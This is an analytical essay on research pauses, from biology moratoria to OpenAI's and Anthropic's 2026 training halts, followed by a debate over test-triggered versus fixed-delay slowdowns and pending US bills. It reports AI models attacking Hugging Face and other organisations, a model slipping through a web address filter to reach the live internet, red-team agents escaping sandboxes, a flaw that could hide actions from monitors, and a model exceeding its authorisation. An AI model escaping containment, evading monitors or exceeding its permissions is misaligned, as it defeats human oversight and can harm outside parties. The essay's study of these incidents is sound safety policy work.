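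The pause was meant to last 60 days, but a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 recommended extending it, and it continued after the two teams had published their papers in May and June. The researchers ended it on 23 January 2013, just over a year after it began. They wrote that the pause had achieved its aims in some countries and nearly done so in others, and that researchers whose governments hadn't yet settled their rules should keep waiting. These included researchers with American funding, whose rules came out the following month. No one is publicly known to have broken the pause.

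The 60 days had been a guess at how long officials would need. Officials needed longer, so the researchers could either resume without rules or wait for them. They waited, and the pause then depended on the rules being ready instead of on a date. The same can happen to any fixed-length pause if the people who called it care more about finishing a particular job than about ending on time.

### Three years without federal money

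Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the most worrying kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at a federal laboratory, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to have that effect on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. It also asked everyone already doing such work, with or without federal money, to stop.

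This pause was always meant to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took over three years. Officials commissioned a study of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits, and an advisory board didn't finish its recommendations until May 2016. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department published a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals.

The NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the pause had originally stopped 21 projects and that the agency had since exempted ten. The government could withhold only its own money, so scientists with other funding could ignore its request to stop without losing a federal grant.

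### OpenAI's pauses

The AI pauses of 2026 were much shorter than the biology pauses, probably because each company set its own conditions and decided for itself when it had met them. The biologists had to wait for a conference or a government to decide when they could resume. The table gives the main cases.

| Company | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks in summer | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
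| **OpenAI** | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| **OpenAI** | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A confirmed repair and further attacks on its own defences |
| **OpenAI** | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | None published |
| **Anthropic** | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Enough progress on safety and security |

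OpenAI had also paused a model on a smaller scale by 20 July. Staff trying out the model, which was built for long-running tasks, saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company cut off access and used the failures to design new tests.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored limited code execution, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning as already over, so outsiders can't tell whether the company chose two weeks in advance or stopped until the repairs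 were done.

The post lists changes that engineers had made or begun. They required stronger sandboxes for code written by models, and arranged the network so that breaking into one part wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. They removed vulnerable services shared between projects, and cut back permissions that had stayed on when nobody needed them. Monitoring had previously missed some of the training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI now required it for all such reinforcement learning and testing with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

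As with the flu research, the fixed part of the pause, in this case two weeks, was too short for the work it was meant to allow. On 18 August, a significant number of projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to the safer environments, and safety research had priority. OpenAI held back its largest run while it used smaller ones to gather evidence about how the models behaved. It restarted the largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

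The third halt followed a containment failure. On 20 September, a model in training was supposed to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the model's search tool returned irrelevant results, and the model tried to query other search engines directly. It later found a gap in the web address filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI wrote, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

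OpenAI stopped that training run at once and later extended the halt to all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The 11 days seem to count from the first stop, so the wider halt was probably a little shorter. The company said it wouldn't resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the model's behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, links the halt to different incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before it announced the pause. OpenAI says the escape was the reason.

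During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Its developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but hadn't released a version with the fix.

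The halt ended on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The public therefore couldn't judge the repairs before training restarted. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the results of their earlier attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

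### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

While that halt was still in force, OpenAI also shelved the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

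Here a propensity evaluation worked as intended. Testers found a fault in one model, and the company did not release it to the public. The September training halt began because a model escaped, and it also covered models that had shown no misbehaviour, since all the models relied on the same defences.

Shelving a release is also a much narrower step than stopping research. OpenAI could keep studying GPT-6.1 and training its successors, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a few weeks after the date planned for GPT-6.1. OpenAI's public account of the decision gave no score that GPT-6.1 had failed to reach, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 would have passed the same test.

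### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had its own containment failures in the summer. A review of 141,000 test runs showed that its models had broken into three organisations. On 31 August it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

The later delay to pre-training is unusual because no particular failure prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said the delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic allowed for an extension from the start, whereas flu researchers extended their pause only when the time ran out. Anthropic hasn't published a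 standard for how much progress would be enough.

Besides moving staff and securing its computing clusters, Anthropic is revising its training environments and pre-training data, according to Mynavi News. A delay at this stage is a good time for these changes, because a company can't easily change the data a model learned from once pre-training is over.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of some new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold until the filters against misuse improve. Anthropic still released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before it went public. By early December, the delay to pre-training still had weeks left.

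### Did the pauses make anything safer?

OpenAI noticed the September escape quickly, which is the best evidence that its summer work helped. Its monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, whereas in July it had needed an internal investigation to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the summer's repairs were incomplete, because a model got through 23 days after the largest run restarted, even though OpenAI had worked on cutting its research off from the internet.

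Neither fact shows what the pauses themselves contributed. Engineers could have extended the monitoring while training continued, and nobody knows how much longer that would have taken because there is no comparable case in which OpenAI kept training. A halt does have one benefit that doesn't depend on such a comparison. OpenAI's agents found real flaws in September, and a model that isn't running can't exploit them before someone repairs them.

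Improvements in the models are even harder to credit to the pauses. In one test OpenAI reported, an automatic reviewer refuses to let a model do something, and the model fails if it retries a similar command or finds a way round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of alignment research, most of which presumably began before the summer. OpenAI also designed, ran and reported the test itself, and most of the gains that either company claims are self-reported in the same way.

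None of these pauses was a complete stop, so they provide little evidence about the effects of one. OpenAI kept doing smaller runs in August, and Anthropic's smaller projects will make up some of the time it loses. Even the September halt covered only the most capable models. The pauses' limited scope may be why the companies could tolerate them, and it fits the forecast that postponing one training run delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

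It's also hard to say how much the companies lost by pausing. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its September halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to halt without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic calls its delays costly. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that by holding back Mythos from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Neither company has put a figure on the revenue or research it lost.

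No other company had agreed to join the AI pauses, so none broke an agreement by continuing its work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped its training run, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 while Anthropic was delaying its next model. The 1974 moratorium and the flu pause show that scientists in a small field can keep a voluntary agreement for months, but the AI companies haven't yet tried to make one.

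## Should test results or the calendar trigger a slowdown?

In 2026 each AI company decided for itself when to stop work and when to resume. People who want binding rules disagree about whether test results or the calendar should decide. The conditional view is that a developer should halt when a model crosses a capability threshold before it has matching safeguards, and resume once it has them. The calendar view is that developers should slow down for a set time whatever the tests show, because tests miss too much and companies gain too much from passing them.

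### The conditional position

The conditional view became company policy in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a kind of document METR had helped develop. Anthropic sorted models by how dangerous they could be and set safety and security standards for each level. If its models advanced faster than its ability to meet those standards, it would pause training until it caught up.

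Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared such policies with a pause in his October 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*. He wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. He thought the policies were a good compromise with people who were less worried. Someone who expects dangerous abilities to be decades away can promise to stop when a test finds them, because they don't expect to have to stop until then. Karnofsky didn't think such policies could replace regulation.

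The compromise works only if the tests notice the danger and the company then keeps its promise. The promises have since become weaker.

### How companies loosened their commitments

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

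Transformer reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would now pause in that situation only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Both changes have a reasonable argument behind them. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the dangerous model still arrives, and the careful company has less influence over what happens next. But American developers are so close in capability that a pledge limited to companies with a big lead will seldom apply to anyone. And if every developer has a clause like OpenAI's, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

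The remaining commitments still have some effect. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's release for several weeks after designating it Critical, and Anthropic delayed its next training run in November although no pledge required it to. Each company interpreted the evidence and chose its own response. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, doubts this can last. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him blaming "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, in which companies that put safety first fall behind.

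### Westover's case for slowing down now

Making the conditions law could fix this, but Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that doing so would be a mistake at present. The essay, on the AI Futures Project's blog, criticises a rule under which, before deploying a model, a company must convince outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

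Westover first assumes that auditors could tell perfectly whether a deployment would cause direct harm. Even then, the rule would ignore the risk of theft. A company's research produces better algorithms as well as models, and a foreign government could steal and use the algorithms even if the company never deployed anything dangerous. Westover cites reports that outside researchers got inside Anthropic's systems. A company following the rule might also slow down too late, like a driver who plans to brake only at the edge of a cliff.

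A promise to stop later is also hard for others to believe. A company that slows down now makes a real sacrifice, which shows rivals and foreign governments that it is serious. If a halt comes without warning, there may be no time to negotiate an international one. Companies would also have a reason to deploy less and run fewer risky tests, since either could trigger a halt, and the public would then know less about what the best models can do.

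Auditors can't tell perfectly whether a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy commercial pressure to approve models. Westover expects companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval.

Loose standards could also let regulators favour some companies over others. A recent case shows how much discretion a government can use without clear criteria. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The administration rescinded the controls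 by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

Westover proposes a six-month deployment lag as a stopgap. Nobody could use a model for AI research until it was six months old. The government could instead forbid research with any model made after January 2026, or cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Companies would use the time to secure themselves against foreign states and work on alignment, while researchers developed a proper science of risk assessment. Westover would then seek an international ban on powerful AI until people know how to build it safely.

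The argument about theft is strongest against rules that cover only deployment. A conditional rule can also cover security, as Anthropic's first policy did, and OpenAI now reviews models before it uses them internally. A six-month lag wouldn't remove the danger of theft either, because the newest models would still be on the company's computers. The lag would mainly delay more dangerous models.

The argument about immature science is harder to answer, because the evidence on elicitation, test awareness and sandbagging gives auditors good reason to doubt a reassuring result. But Westover also wants governments to set the pace partly by assessing the risk of particular models, once they can do that competently. Westover and the conditional side therefore disagree largely about what to do until then.

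### What a fixed delay can't do

A fixed delay holds up a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one, and it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has solved the problem. If engineers fix a fault on day 20 of a 180-day pause, the company waits another 160 days unnecessarily. If they haven't fixed it by day 180, the rule still allows the model's release. Decision-makers then need another basis for extending the pause or resuming work, probably an assessment of the risk.

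Lifland and colleagues add that a constant restriction tends to gain most of its extra time too early, while models are still fairly weak. They would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. A fixed delay also gives companies little incentive to be careful. If staff catch a model trying to give its successor its own aims, the company should withdraw the model and fix the problem, but a general slowdown doesn't require it to. A company that must show low risk has a reason to do both, and to choose a safer design even if it is slower or costs more to run.

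For these reasons, Lifland and colleagues think the best regime, if governments could run it well, would set a maximum level of risk and have several outside teams estimate each company's risk. In their deliberately rough example, racing at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that averages roughly 1% per company per month, which they call "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

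Nobody can currently estimate such a risk to within a percentage point, so a company and its critics could argue about the number indefinitely. Lifland and colleagues accept that companies would press assessors to report low risk, and that a badly run risk-based rule could displace rules that are harder to game. A rule based on a model's age has fewer of these problems. It treats all companies alike, and it has little downside if new models barely speed up research, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it.

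The group is confident that it would be good to slow down aggressively once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start slowing down aggressively now.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, releasing a dangerous one causes 1,000 units of harm, and delaying any model causes 15. If developers release every model without delay, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units per model.

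Now suppose developers test every model and delay only those that raise an alarm. The test catches a share s of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and also raises false alarms on 10% of safe ones, which make up 95% × 10% = 9.5% of all models. The expected loss is:

50 × (1 − s) + 15 × (0.05 × s + 0.095)

The total loss is the harm from dangerous models that the test misses plus the loss from delays. If the test catches 60% of dangerous models, the total is 20 + 1.875, or about 22. If it catches only 10%, the total is 45 + 1.5 = 46.5.

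A fixed delay applies to every model. If the extra time lets people find and fix 40% of the dangers, the loss is 15 + 50 × 0.6 = 45. Developers could also delay every model and test it during the wait.

| Rule | Loss if the test catches 60% | Loss if the test catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything at once | 50 | 50 |
| Delay only after an alarm | 22 | 46.5 |
| Delay every model | 45 | 45 |
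| Delay every model and test it too | 27 | 42 |

In this comparison, a good test alone does much better than a fixed delay, while a poor test does slightly worse. The two do equally well when the test catches about 13% of dangerous models. Using both is best when the test catches less than about a third. Above that, the certain loss from delaying every safe model outweighs the benefit of catching more dangerous ones.

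The calculation generously assumes that developers fix every danger the test detects within the same delay, at no further cost. It also assumes that a danger the test misses is as likely as any other to turn up during the wait. If both methods miss the same subtle problems, the combination does worse than the table suggests. The calculation also counts only harm after release, so it leaves out theft and accidents inside the company, which are central to Westover's argument.

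It also assumes that companies always act on an alarm, but commercial pressure can lead them to explain some alarms away. Once they ignore slightly more than half of the alarms, the combined rule becomes the better choice, even with a test that catches 60% of dangerous models.

Whether to add a fixed delay also depends on how much harm a dangerous release would cause. If it caused 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the test that catches 60% would leave a loss of about 202, and adding the delay would reduce that to 135. So someone who fears extinction could reasonably want a delay on top of good tests, while someone worried about a bad but recoverable accident might not.

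### A minimum wait that an agency can extend

Amodei's proposed waiting period mixes the two approaches, because it sets a minimum wait that an agency could lengthen. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei also wants companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent tests. The minimum wait gives some protection when a test misses a danger, and the extension helps when the minimum isn't long enough.

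Much depends on what happens if the agency does nothing. If the agency must act to extend the wait, an agency that is short of staff or under political pressure will let models through by default. If the wait continues until the agency is satisfied, a staff shortage will delay safe models.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would require the government to evaluate a model before release but wouldn't let the evaluators block it. If they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November has a similar deadline. When the evaluators run out of time, such a rule amounts to a short fixed delay.

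### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer, compares three broad bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Narrower proposals would rely on emergency powers or ban the most powerful AI.

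| Proposal | Who checks the models | What would stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE AI Act**, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failing federal safety standards, a finding of unacceptable danger, or an emergency order |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organizations | Lack of approval to release it |
| **FRONTIER Act**, revised | Independent verification organizations | A government decision that it is dangerous |
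| **AI Kill Switch Act** | No regular checks; companies report incidents | A shutdown order after an incident |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A court order, on evidence of a near-term catastrophe |
| **Sanders and Casar's bill** | Not specified in its summary | A permanent ban on superintelligence |

None of the three broad bills sets a waiting period. SAFE AI comes closest to slowing development directly. Under that bill, the government's testing center could limit how fast models' capabilities grow or the resources companies put into development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which addresses part of Westover's objection.

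*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. Jacobs and Beyer are Democrats and Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE AI the only one of the three broad bills with sponsors from both parties.

The bill would also give a lot of work to a small center with no permanent leader. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will be about 23 times as long by then.

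MONITOR, which Schiff introduced, puts the burden of proof on developers, since they could not release any model without approval. In a September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also have required companies to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report safety incidents (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). States could not have added some new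 duties of their own under that version. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that are more protective. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

### How high to set the bar for stopping

Anthropic's draft bill shows how a conditional rule can be strict as written but rarely take effect. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only to prevent a disaster it could foresee happening soon, one that would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

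Such a high bar protects companies from arbitrary orders, a real concern after the export controls in June. But the government would have to prove the danger, while under MONITOR the developer must win approval. In the worked example's terms, Anthropic's bar would produce few false alarms but miss more of the dangerous models, particularly those whose abilities testers suspect but can't demonstrate. Anthropic circulated this draft before Amodei proposed the waiting period, which wouldn't depend on such proof.

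Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order that a system be slowed or shut down after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents that occur outside red teaming and other structured tests. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

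Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for people who develop it. A permanent ban can't end too soon, as a pause can, but it would still require tests. The proposal's summary defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", so someone would have to measure how close a model had come to that level, and a company could dispute the result.

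### Objections from the White House and the industry

President Trump rejects the case for regulation altogether. WLRN reports that he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong rules would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Trump's financial objection has some force against a ban or a long halt, but much less against a waiting period, because companies could keep selling their existing models and, under Amodei's version, release new ones.

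The administration prefers voluntary commitments but has begun to set deadlines for them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe MONITOR's licensing system as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach. If they are right, the White House may object less to the government holding back a model than to Congress setting the terms.

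Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because of China. Westover accepts that a conditional halt could last so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. A six-month deployment lag would probably fit within that time, but an open-ended halt might not.

The November elections improved the prospects for legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Supporters would therefore need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.
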